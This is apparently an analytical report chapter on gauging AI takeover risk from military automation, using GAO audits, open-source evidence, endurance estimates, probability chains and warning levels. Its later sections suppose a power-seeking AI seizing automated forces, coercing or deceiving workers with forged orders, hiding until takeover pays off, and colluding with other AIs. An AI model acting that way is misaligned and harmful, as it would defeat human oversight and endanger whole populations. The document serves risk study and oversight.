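A military can also change how it works without touching the rules on using weapons. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. The department said it didn't modify the rules for using them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes what it did change:

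- Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- An official who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

There is a good case for hurrying the paperwork, because enemy drones kill people during the delay. But an official with doubts now faces more work and scrutiny for refusing a weapon than for agreeing to it. Officials still have the same formal power to reject a weapon, but they probably have less power to do so in practice. Someone who compared only the rules of use before and after September would have recorded no change.

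To distinguish changes in wording from changes in practice, an analyst can record two dates for each change, when the text appeared and when someone outside the chain of command first confirmed the practice. The confirmation might come from an exercise report, an inspector general, battlefield wreckage or a contract that specifies the new function. For the targeting doctrine, the first date is April 2026 and the second is blank. If investigators confirmed in March 2028 that AI was initiating strikes while people only monitored it, the gap would be 23 months.

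Twenty such pairs would be enough for a rough test of whether permission comes first. If it came first in 17 of them, typically by two years, a new permission would be a useful warning. If it came first in only 11, the analyst's time would be better spent on exercises and contracts. The test would be biased towards practices that somebody observed, so the analyst should also list permissions with no observed practice after five years. The senior review would have been on that list in 2019.

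## Working with classified and missing data

An analyst who wants to know how a military behaves in practice will find that many of the facts are missing, either because they are secret or because nobody measured them. Recording the reason for each gap is worthwhile because indirect evidence can sometimes reveal a secret number, but a number nobody has collected will be available only if somebody starts collecting it.

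### What three governments publish

The ratings in this table are judgments about late 2026. "Withheld" covers classified records and unclassified records that a government doesn't release. "Unknown" means that outsiders can't tell whether the government has the data.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and delays of major weapons | Public | Withheld | Withheld |
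| Policy and doctrine on autonomy | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public |
| Spending on uncrewed systems | Partly public | Partly public | Withheld |
| Maintenance hours | Partly public | Withheld | Withheld |
| Number of weapons in stock | Partly public | Withheld | Withheld |
| What each weapon does without an operator | Partly public | Withheld | Withheld |
| Approvals and waivers for autonomous weapons | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
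| Weapons that a network can task or fire | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Labor hours per weapon across all suppliers | Probably never collected | Unknown | Unknown |
| How often officers catch the software's mistakes | Probably never collected | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unattended endurance of bases and units | Probably never collected | Unknown | Unknown |

The American column looks open partly because GAO publishes so much. For example, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that some of the costliest programmes are delaying their milestones. But American policy is only partly public, because the 2026 targeting doctrine is unpublished and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. China's spending counts as "partly public" because of its procurement notices.

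The last three rows are the most important for takeover risk, and the main obstacle to filling them in is probably uncollected data rather than secrecy. The Pentagon, for example, can't count its own AI workers. GAO recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying them. The department planned to finish assigning codes to their jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and as of September 2025 it had not given GAO a further update.

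### Why states hide the numbers, and why some inflate them

If a military disclosed which of its drones can find a target without a radio link, it would also reveal which ones jamming can stop. An enemy could use stockpile figures to work out how long a force can keep fighting. A list of approved autonomous weapons would reveal some of them years before they entered service.

Secrecy also spares officials embarrassment. The Pentagon classified the number of drones Replicator fielded, which kept the numbers from China but hid how far the programme had fallen short. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive mattered more.

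Governments exaggerate their military capabilities to frighten enemies, impress voters and sell weapons. In May 2018 Russia paraded the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, through Red Square after testing it in Syria. A Russian military research institute then reported that the robot had repeatedly lost contact with its operators there, and that they could control it only from a few hundred metres away. An analyst who relied on the parade would have wrongly concluded that Russia had a usable armed ground robot, the kind that matters most for a coup.

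A claim is more believable when it goes against the interests of whoever makes it, so the institute's report deserves more weight than the parade. An analyst can add a column to a database recording who made each claim and what they stood to gain.

### What GAO's auditors found out

GAO has access that journalists and academics lack, so its work is a good test of how much an outsider could learn with official help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which it calls Responsible AI. The approach is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department has signalled that people should follow the memo, but that it isn't binding.

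GAO auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

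Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they hadn't. Seven said somebody would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries NPR's account, adds that some projects were at an early stage, and that may excuse a few of these answers.

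The answers about risk are easy to misread. An office may have identified risks because it looked for them, so a targeting system with no identified risks could be more worrying than one with some. "Don't know" is a more informative answer, because if the people building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, there probably isn't a firm plan to do so.

GAO warns that its sample can't represent the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten officials, three "don't know" answers would mean the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, or between about 25 and 250 of the 378 projects.

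The review was also slow. The audit began in September 2024, and officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, more than a year before publication. The survey collected officials' descriptions of their own projects, which are weaker evidence than the results of an exercise or a test.

Some of the obstacles officials described would remain even if nothing were classified. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. The military can't give auditors information that its suppliers haven't shared. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive targeting work takes place.

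The review was most precise about staffing. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for the office in charge of Responsible AI, including an ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That is one person for every 126 known projects, although each part of the department is supposed to do most of the work on its own projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other projects, such as guidance on generative AI.

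The department agreed to give the council a charter and address its low staffing, but GAO told NPR that neither had happened by 22 October. The low staffing may reflect a choice about priorities. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

An analyst can use the number of filled positions as an indicator in its own right. It is easy to collect, hard to exaggerate and comparable from year to year. However, it measures only how many people are checking the software, not how much the software is allowed to do.

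### What Congress must be told

Three laws require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists them:

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 | Weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Every year from 31 December 2025 to the end of 2029 |
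| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 | Each waiver of the directive, with its rationale and expected length | Within 30 days |

Section 1066 comes closest to what an analyst needs. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text under *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The first report should cover all earlier years, so it would show whether the senior review has ever approved or rejected a weapon. The law requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex, and it doesn't require anyone to publish either.

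No copy of the first report appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon submitted it. In March 2026, three months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons. A member of the defense committees could ask for the report and press for the release of its unclassified part, which would be much easier than passing another law.

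Publishing the lists would still leave large gaps. Section 1066 has the word "deployment" in its title, but it doesn't require information on how many of each weapon the military owns or where they are. The lists would also omit any weapon that never went to the senior review, so an empty list wouldn't prove that the country has no autonomous attack weapons.

Some lawmakers have tried to widen these reports. In June 2026 Representative Ilhan Omar proposed an amendment that would add an assessment of how the review and use of these weapons ensure human command responsibility (Omar (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from the same month, would require a summary of autonomous weapons twice a year for up to six years, along with public standards for testing their AI. Arms Control Association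 reports that the Senate committee's defense bill would also make the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential fighting skills. An honest assessment would help fill one of the "never collected" gaps, because a manual fallback only works if people still have the skills for it.

More reports won't help much if nobody has time to write or read them carefully. Fortune (2026) notes that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and that the Pentagon now uses AI to write some of them. That is a reasonable way to save time on routine reports, but a deceptive system could leave something out of a list of autonomous weapons. Committee staff should compare such a list with the signed approvals.

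### Federal inventories of AI

American agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. The Defense Department is exempt, so its weapons and targeting systems don't appear in the inventories.

The figure of 378 presumably comes from the inventory that the department compiles itself. An early version of that inventory left out all classified work, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The GAO report is the public version of a sensitive report and omits some information at the department's request.

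Even a complete inventory would be a poor measure of automation, because it would count a program that sorts invoices and one that recommends targets as one use each. An analyst with access should look up each entry's function, its users and any weapons it connects to.

### Evidence from open sources

Where governments publish nothing, researchers can examine what a military leaves behind, what it buys and whom it hires.

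The wreckage of a weapon shows which functions its hardware could support. Investigators photograph each circuit board, read the markings on the chips and look for the cameras, radios and computers that a function would need. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of parts from the V2U, the Russian drone that CSIS sometimes, but not consistently, describes as fully autonomous. The parts included a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia module powerful enough to recognise objects on board. This is good evidence that the drone could pick its own targets, but proving that it did so on any flight would require the software or the flight logs, and a crash often destroys both. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russia's use of foreign parts.

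Satellite images can reveal a factory before it makes anything. Analysts compare images taken months apart, measure new buildings and count trucks and parked cars. In June 2023 the White House released an image of a site in Russia's Alabuga industrial zone, where it said Russia was building a drone factory with Iranian help. Later commercial images showed the site growing. But satellite images don't show whether robots or people do the work inside. A full car park suggests human workers, but an empty one doesn't prove automation, because workers may come by bus.

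**Trade records** are useful once an analyst knows which parts a weapon contains. In 2022 researchers at RUSI identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian military systems. An analyst can search customs data for such parts and estimate how many weapons the imports could supply. Reuters examined Russian records alongside RUSI's work and found thousands of shipments of Western electronics that arrived after the invasion of Ukraine. The same chip may go into a missile or a washing machine, and smugglers mislabel cargo, so this method works best for unusual parts with few civilian uses.

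Job advertisements can show what labor a factory needs. The number of vacancies gives a rough idea of growth, and the required skills suggest whether a plant needs robot technicians or people to assemble parts by hand. But advertisements can also be misleading. In 2024 the Associated Press reported on advertisements for Alabuga that offered young women from Africa a work-study programme in fields such as catering. Some of them learned only after they arrived that they would be assembling attack drones. Their accounts were strong evidence that the factory relied on manual labor, which the advertisements alone would not have revealed.

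Soldiers' videos give the most direct view of a weapon in use. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry nearby. To check such a video, an analyst matches the landscape to satellite images, looks for earlier copies of the video and compares the damage with other footage. Events outside the frame are harder to check. The robots had operators, but the video doesn't show how many, or who decided to hold fire when the soldiers gave up. Units also tend to publish their successes, so failures, such as a robot getting stuck in mud, rarely appear.

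### Combining three weak sources

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many armed ground robots a country has. The government says nothing, but its only factory has been open for two years and there is evidence from three sources:

| Source | Evidence | Robots built |
|---|---|---:|
| Satellite images | Truck traffic suggests 40 to 100 robots a month for 24 months | 960–2,400 |
| Trade data | 3,000 imported cameras, of which 60 to 90 percent go into robots, two in each | 900–1,350 |
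| Soldiers' videos | 20 different serial numbers, the highest of which is 1,000 | 1,000–1,160 |

The last row relies on a method from the Second World War, when Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production. For the period from mid-1940 to late 1942 they arrived at 246 tanks a month. German records later gave 245, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,400. The best single estimate is the highest number seen, plus the average gap between the numbers:

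1,000 + 1,000 ÷ 20 − 1 = 1,049

The upper limit is 1,160 because a highest number of only 1,000 would be surprising if the total were any larger. If 20 robots are picked at random from 1,160, the chance that none has a number above 1,000 is about 5 percent.

The overlap of the first two rows, 960 to 1,350, is the safer range to report. All three rows overlap from 1,000 to 1,160, but that range depends entirely on the serial numbers, and the factory might skip some or start again at 1 with a new model. The estimate from serial numbers does fall inside the wider range, which is mildly reassuring.

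The analyst must then subtract losses. If videos confirm 150 destroyed robots and the true number could be as high as 400, the country still has between 560 and 1,200:

960 − 400 = 560

1,350 − 150 = 1,200

Both ends of the range combine unfavourable assumptions, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle. Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the threshold. An analyst who thinks 500 robots could hold the capital doesn't need a better estimate, while one who thinks it would take 1,000 can't yet tell whether there are enough robots.

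Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. The analyst may have learned from wreckage that each robot has two cameras. If newer models have only one, the same imports could supply up to 2,700 robots. That figure would be hard to reconcile with the serial numbers. The conflict would be a good reason to look for wreckage of a newer model, but the analyst could miss it by averaging the rows.

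None of this shows how many of the robots can fire without approval. That number needs a separate estimate, which might easily range from none to all of them.

### Deception, attention and silence

Every source above is open to deception. Russia sends cheap decoy drones such as the Gerbera, many of them without warheads, alongside its attack drones, so a count of incoming aircraft can overstate its firepower. A factory can move trucks at night, and a ministry can publish a false procurement notice. Analysts should place more trust in a conclusion supported by customs records, satellite images and wreckage together, because each would have to be faked separately. A future AI system with access to a military's records might be able to fake more kinds of evidence at once than people could, which would make physical evidence such as wreckage more valuable.

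Open sources also reveal more about weapons that have been used in war. Thousands of cameras film the fighting in Ukraine, and researchers can examine the remains of Russian weapons. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is almost no wreckage of its newest drones to examine. A database built from open sources could easily rank Russia above China for autonomy because more Russian weapons have been filmed and recovered. Comparing only the kinds of evidence that exist for both countries, such as procurement notices or footage from exercises, makes the ranking fairer but leaves much less evidence to base it on.

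Then there is the temptation to treat "we found nothing" as "there is nothing". How much silence should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country has fielded a drone that picks its own targets, and a search finds no sign of one. If the search would have found such a drone 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 9 percent:

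0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If it would have found the drone only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to just 41 percent:

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

For a secretive country at peace, 30 percent may be too high. A database should have separate codes for "searched and found nothing", "not searched" and "searched, but unlikely to find it", but many leave the cell blank in all three cases.

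### Confidential inspection

Inspectors with security clearances could collect information that satellites can't, by reading approval logs, testing what a weapon does when no operator responds, and counting the weapons that accept digital orders. They could then publish a coarse estimate, such as "between a quarter and half of attack drones can fire without approval", and keep the details secret.

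GAO already works this way inside the United States when it issues a public version of a sensitive report. The best-known precedent between rivals is New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged detailed lists of their forces while publishing only some of the totals. The arrangement depended on both governments' continued consent, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

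The security objection is strong. An inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks also learns how to disguise a tank from it, and a report on which systems lack a manual fallback would be very useful to a hacker or to an AI system planning a takeover. Cheating is also easier with software than it was with missiles, because a military could install a different version the day after the inspectors left.

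This makes inspections of targeting software between the United States and China unlikely any time soon. Domestic inspection is much more realistic because the inspectors work for the same government and can be prosecuted for leaks. They could start by measuring how often officers catch planted errors and how long units can work with the network off, neither of which requires learning how any target-recognition software works. They should keep the results off the networks they are testing.

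## Turning the indicators into an estimate of takeover risk

An analyst may want to combine the figures for weapons, networks, factories and mechanics into one number, but no organisation appears to have published an index that measures military automation against a threshold for AI takeover. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that the basis for such an index is also missing, and calls for a formal framework for gradual loss of control over military AI and for research into the tipping points.

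The closest thing to such an estimate is the AI Safety Clock from the Swiss business school IMD, which covers AI in general. IMD started it at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 18 minutes by March 2026 (*AI Safety Clock moves closer to midnight as agentic AI goes mainstream*, 2026). The clock covers how well AI reasons, how independently it works, and how much it can do in the physical world, including with weapons (IMD, *AI Safety Clock*). IMD combines expert opinion with a proprietary dashboard that follows over 1,000 websites, so outsiders can't recalculate the reading. IMD doesn't offer it as a prediction. The clock could also move because a company released a better chatbot, even if military automation hadn't changed.

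Indexes of military power have the opposite problem. The *Global Militarisation Index* (Bayer, Albert and colleagues, 2021) combines spending, personnel and heavy weapons, and leaves novel weapons to future development of the index. A country that replaced 50,000 soldiers with robots could therefore appear less militarised. Vision of Humanity's *New Methodology Ranks Military Might* introduces a measure of military technology and notes that technology may be reducing the need for large forces. RWTH Aachen's *Military-Technical Transformation* describes plans for an index that would sort states into leaders, followers and laggards. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a public map of countries' military AI policies. None of these is designed to show how long a force would keep working if people refused to cooperate.

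An analyst would therefore have to build the estimate from scratch. The three main ways are to average the scores, find the function that fails first, or multiply probabilities. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose an analyst scores each function by the percentage of its normal output that it could keep up for a month without people:

| Function | Force A | Force B |
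|---|---:|---:|
| Finding targets | 95 | 50 |
| Choosing targets | 95 | 50 |
| Moving | 95 | 50 |
| Supplying | 95 | 50 |
| Arming weapons | 0 | 50 |
| **Average** | **76** | **50** |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **50** |

Force A has the higher average, but it can't attack anything if the people who arm its weapons refuse. Force B could carry on at about half its normal rate in the same situation. The average is misleading because a high score for one function, such as surveillance with cameras, can't make up for a zero in another, such as arming missiles.

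Something similar could happen with an index of the drones in Ukraine. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That increase would raise an average, but he also writes that all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot, though Russia's disputed V2U may be an exception. Better navigation would hardly help if the pilots stopped work.

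Giving more weight to important functions doesn't fix this. If arming weapons counted for half the index, Force A would still score 47.5. A geometric mean, the fifth root of the five scores' product, does give Force A a zero. But if 1 percent of its weapons could arm themselves, the geometric mean would rise to 38, even though the force could launch only one attack in a hundred.

The lowest score has a weakness too, because it would stay at zero even if a military automated four out of five human-run functions over ten years. Analysts can track this change by also publishing the number of functions in which a walkout would stop the force.

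### Finding what runs out first

Measuring unattended endurance in days makes the weakest function easier to see. The right-hand column lists how many people would have to cooperate to keep each function going for 90 days.

| Function | Days without people | People needed for 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operators | 30 | 40 |
| Ammunition | 20 | 300 |
| Repair | 14 | 150 |
| Power | 3 | 10 |

The figure for operators means that software could do their work for 30 days before needing new instructions. The four functions average almost 17 days, but this force would stop after three, when its robots and radios lost power. Doubling its ammunition would raise the average to nearly 22 days, but the force would still stop after three.

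If the force installed solar panels and batteries that could run unattended for a year, its endurance would rise from 3 days to 14. A small construction contract might therefore matter more than a billion-dollar order for drones. When data are missing, an analyst can use a range in the same calculation. If power might last from 2 to 20 days, the force's endurance is 2 to 14 days, because repair still fails on day 14.

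The method treats the functions as separate, but they often affect each other. A force that fired half as often could make its ammunition last 40 days, and a power cut might stop the repair robots too.

The right-hand column matters if an AI system could win people over. The force would last 14 days with the help of ten power workers, 20 days with 150 repairers as well, and 90 days with all 500 people. Three days might be enough to seize a capital but not to keep control of a country.

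### Multiplying probabilities

Endurance shows what a force could do, not how likely a takeover is. One way to estimate that is to break a takeover into steps, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the period up to 2070:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---:|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at some important tasks | 65% |
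| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5 percent. The last of the six is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be, so the figure for takeover itself is the product of the first five, or 5.4 percent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

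An analyst of military automation needs a chain with military steps:

takeover by force = AI seeks power × it gains command of a force × the force is strong enough

For a military with little automation, the calculation might be:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

For a highly automated one, it might be:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent

Data on networks and software updates help analysts estimate whether an AI system could gain command of an automated force. Endurance, factory output and the number of ground robots help them estimate whether that force would be strong enough to take over. None of these figures shows whether an AI system would seek power, because that depends mostly on how developers build and train it.

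Two analysts who agree on every military figure could still reach very different estimates of takeover risk. If one puts the chance that an AI system seeks power at 1 percent and the other puts it at 50 percent, their estimates for the highly automated military are 0.25 percent and 12.5 percent. But both would find that automation had made a takeover by force 12.5 times as likely, so that ratio is safer to publish than either percentage.

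Even the ratio is correct only if automation doesn't affect whether an AI system tries to take over, but it might. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals could behave well long after people start using it, because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. An automated army would improve its chances of success. If that doubled the probability of an attempt, the risk for the highly automated military would be 5 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

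War could also raise several of the probabilities at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that conflicts short of great-power war could make militaries more likely to deploy AI they can't control, and make the results worse if they do. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses.

Carlsmith discusses three ways in which chains like his can mislead:

- **People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.** An AI system that had gained command of an army would probably be very capable, so the army would be more dangerous in its hands than in those of an average system.
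- **Adding steps tends to lower the answer.** Suppose an analyst splits "gains command" into four smaller steps. Giving each a 70 percent chance may feel generous, but the product is only 24 percent, less than half the original 50.
- **The conclusion can be true even if a step is false.** An AI system might take over without an army, so the product is a lower bound.

He adds that using very few steps has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

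Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that using a single multiplication for every kind of AI catastrophe would hide important differences between them, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. An analyst can instead write a separate chain for each route to takeover and add the results, as long as the routes don't overlap. Suppose automation raises the risk from routes that use a government's army from 0.2 to 2.5 percent, a 12.5-fold increase. If all other routes add up to 1 percent, the total risk rises from 1.2 to 3.5 percent, which is about a threefold increase.

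### Updating on new evidence

The earlier calculation about failed searches used Bayes' rule, which also works when an analyst does find something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a country is near its threshold, meaning within two years of crossing it. The country then holds an exercise in which an air base flies for two weeks without its mechanics. The analyst would expect to see such an exercise in 30 percent of countries near the threshold and 10 percent of the others, so it is three times likelier if the threshold is near:

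(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percent

Suppose there are 1,000 countries and 20 of them are near the threshold. Six of those 20 hold the exercise, and so do 98 of the other 980. Only 6 of the 104 countries that hold the exercise are near the threshold, so most of the alarms are false.

The factor of three is a judgment. If the exercise were only 1.5 times as likely near the threshold as otherwise, the estimate would be 3 percent, and if it were ten times as likely, the estimate would be 17 percent. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the estimate from 5.8 to 15.5 percent, but only if the two were independent. A large budget request and a new robotics command might both result from one minister's decision, in which case an analyst who updated fully on each would count that decision twice.

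The 5.8 percent isn't the probability of a takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover by force is 2.5 percent for a country near its threshold and 0.2 percent for any other:

Before: 0.02 × 2.5% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.25%

After: 0.058 × 2.5% + 0.942 × 0.2% ≈ 0.33%

The exercise almost tripled the estimated chance that the country was near its threshold but raised the estimate of takeover risk by only about a third.

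### Tying warning levels to actions

A minister who hears that the risk has risen from 0.25 to 0.33 percent still doesn't know what to do. The Doomsday Clock, which a board at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets, has a similar problem, because it attracts attention but no government has to act when it moves. In January 2026 the board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, compared with 17 minutes in 1991, according to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

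Carlsmith draws a similar lesson from climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s, yet it kept getting worse.

Governments could instead agree in advance what each reading will lead to:

| Level | Trigger | Action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Endurance below 3 days | Publish the figures every year |
| 2 | Endurance of 3 to 13 days, or one network can fire a fifth of all weapons | Hold surprise exercises with the network off |
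| 3 | Endurance of 14 to 89 days, or one supplier can update half of all weapons | Connect no more weapons until an independent body approves every update |
| 4 | Endurance of 90 days or more | Disconnect some weapons and return some functions to people |

The force with three days of power would be at level 2, and installing the solar panels would move it to level 3. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a comparable system for military AI agents, in which the lowest of six measures of human control determines which of five preset responses applies.

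Cheap actions should have lower triggers than expensive ones. A rough rule is to act when the probability that the country is near its threshold exceeds the cost of the action divided by its value if the country really is near:

- An exercise that costs $20 million and would be worth $500 million is justified above 4 percent.
- Halting a drone purchase at a cost of $100 million, for the same benefit, is justified above 20 percent.

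The rise from 2 to 5.8 percent would therefore justify the exercise but not the halt. This rule stops being useful if someone values preventing a takeover at many trillions of dollars, because it would then justify almost any action. Some of those actions could themselves be dangerous, for example by causing a country to lose a war.

Automation may rise fastest in a major war, when a government would be least willing to disconnect its weapons. The government would probably abandon a strict rule, so it would be better to allow waivers that expire after 90 days unless the legislature renews them. But Carlsmith can imagine frightening failures leading to large-scale bans on certain automated systems. Officials could respond to such a failure faster if they had already written the rules.

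Governments should lower the warning level only when they have measured a fall in automation, not because a year has passed with few visible incidents. Carlsmith expects such incidents to become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, even if the systems are no safer.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Once a number triggers an action, people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, commanders can order more sorties without getting closer to winning. Steckler recalls that the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and the bombs dropped in Vietnam were an infamously poor measure of success.

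A military that wanted to stay at level 2 could keep 13 days of spare parts at the base and the rest in a warehouse that inspectors don't count. It could divide one network into two on paper while the same company kept updating both. If the trigger were the share of weapons that fire without approval, the military could add an approval button that officers press without looking.

Manipulation can also make automation look higher than it is. According to IMD, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in his January 2026 strategy that the Pentagon would become an "AI-first warfighting force". Officers who expect promotion for adopting AI may exaggerate how much they use it. The index could therefore understate automation in a country that fears the warning levels and overstate it in one that rewards automation.

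Surprise tests are harder to manipulate than reports. Leaving a few indicators out of the triggers also helps. If a base loses half its mechanics and flies just as much, but still reports 13 days of endurance, inspectors should find out why. They should also count some of the stock by hand, in case the supply records are false.

### People who would help an AI system

An AI system might not need to replace people if it could get them to work for it. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to do this. If these methods succeeded, a force with three days of endurance without human help could last for months, and its low level of automation would be falsely reassuring.

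The number of people it needs still matters, because any of them might expose the plan. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently. The chance that nobody does is:

- 10 people: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent
- 500 people: 0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 percent

An AI system could quite plausibly recruit the ten power workers in secret and get 14 days, but it would almost certainly fail to recruit all 500 people in secret and get 90 days.

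This reply is much weaker against deception, because technicians who receive normal-looking orders have nothing to report. If each one has only a 0.1 percent chance of noticing and reporting something, there is a 61 percent chance that all 500 stay silent. The calculation also assumes that the technicians act independently, but a convincing forgery could fool everyone at once, and one public warning might make hundreds of people stop work. This is another reason to record how many people can check their orders.

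Military automation makes it easier for an AI system to coerce people. Without weapons, a system would struggle to keep a power station's staff under threat for a year. A few armed robots at the gates could make the threat credible, so even a small automated force might let the system compel the human labor it needed.

### Robots that arrive before the statistics

Annual data may be too slow. IMD reports that Ukraine's drone production rose from 2.2 million in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025, and Ukraine did this with human workers during a war. Statistics published six months after the end of the year are 18 months old when the next edition replaces them. By then, a robot force that doubles every year will be 2.8 times as large as the latest figure, and one that doubles every three months will be 64 times as large. At the faster rate, a country listed with 50 armed robots could have 3,200.

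Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could develop weapons rapidly without human workers who might expose the project. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, a figure that could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots that cheap could do much of the work of building more robots. A threshold that looked ten years away could then be reached within one or two years.

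Physical shortages are the best reason to doubt such a sudden build-up. According to Vision of Humanity, more than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls. Steckler says that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that no such alternatives exist yet. AI might help find substitutes, but companies would still need time to build mines and factories.

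Shortages of Chinese parts would do much less to slow China. IMD says nearly 90 percent of the humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025 were Chinese. Most civilian robots would make poor soldiers, but the factories that build them could be a starting point for making military ones.

Analysts can get earlier warning by tracking monthly orders for motors, magnets and batteries, and estimating how many robots a country could have in 90 days. A country with 50 armed robots and factories that can make 400 a month could have 1,250 by then. Using that estimate as the trigger would give a government only three months to react, but that is better than learning of the buildup a year late.

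### The balance between states

A country can't tell from its own figures whether it is safe from another country's robots. Suppose Country A's force could operate for 3 days without people and Country B's for 60. A's analysts might report a low risk even though an AI system that seized B's force could use it to attack A. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress might let one country dominate all the others. Taking over that country could then be enough to control the rest of the world.

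Country A could make itself more vulnerable by cutting its automation. An AI system would have a harder time seizing A's army, but that army might be less able to resist country B's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how countries feel they must quickly match each other's new military AI. If a warning level required A to disconnect its weapons, A might therefore not follow that rule for long unless B accepted it too.

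Several automated armies could be safer than one if they were independent. If three countries had equally strong automated forces with separate software, an AI system that seized one would control a third of the total and might have to fight the other two. If two of the countries bought their software from the same supplier, the AI system might seize both forces and control two thirds. Analysts could therefore calculate the largest share of the world's automated forces that any one AI system, supplier or intruder could direct. This figure would understate the risk if AI systems with different goals cooperated against people, a possibility that Carlsmith raises.

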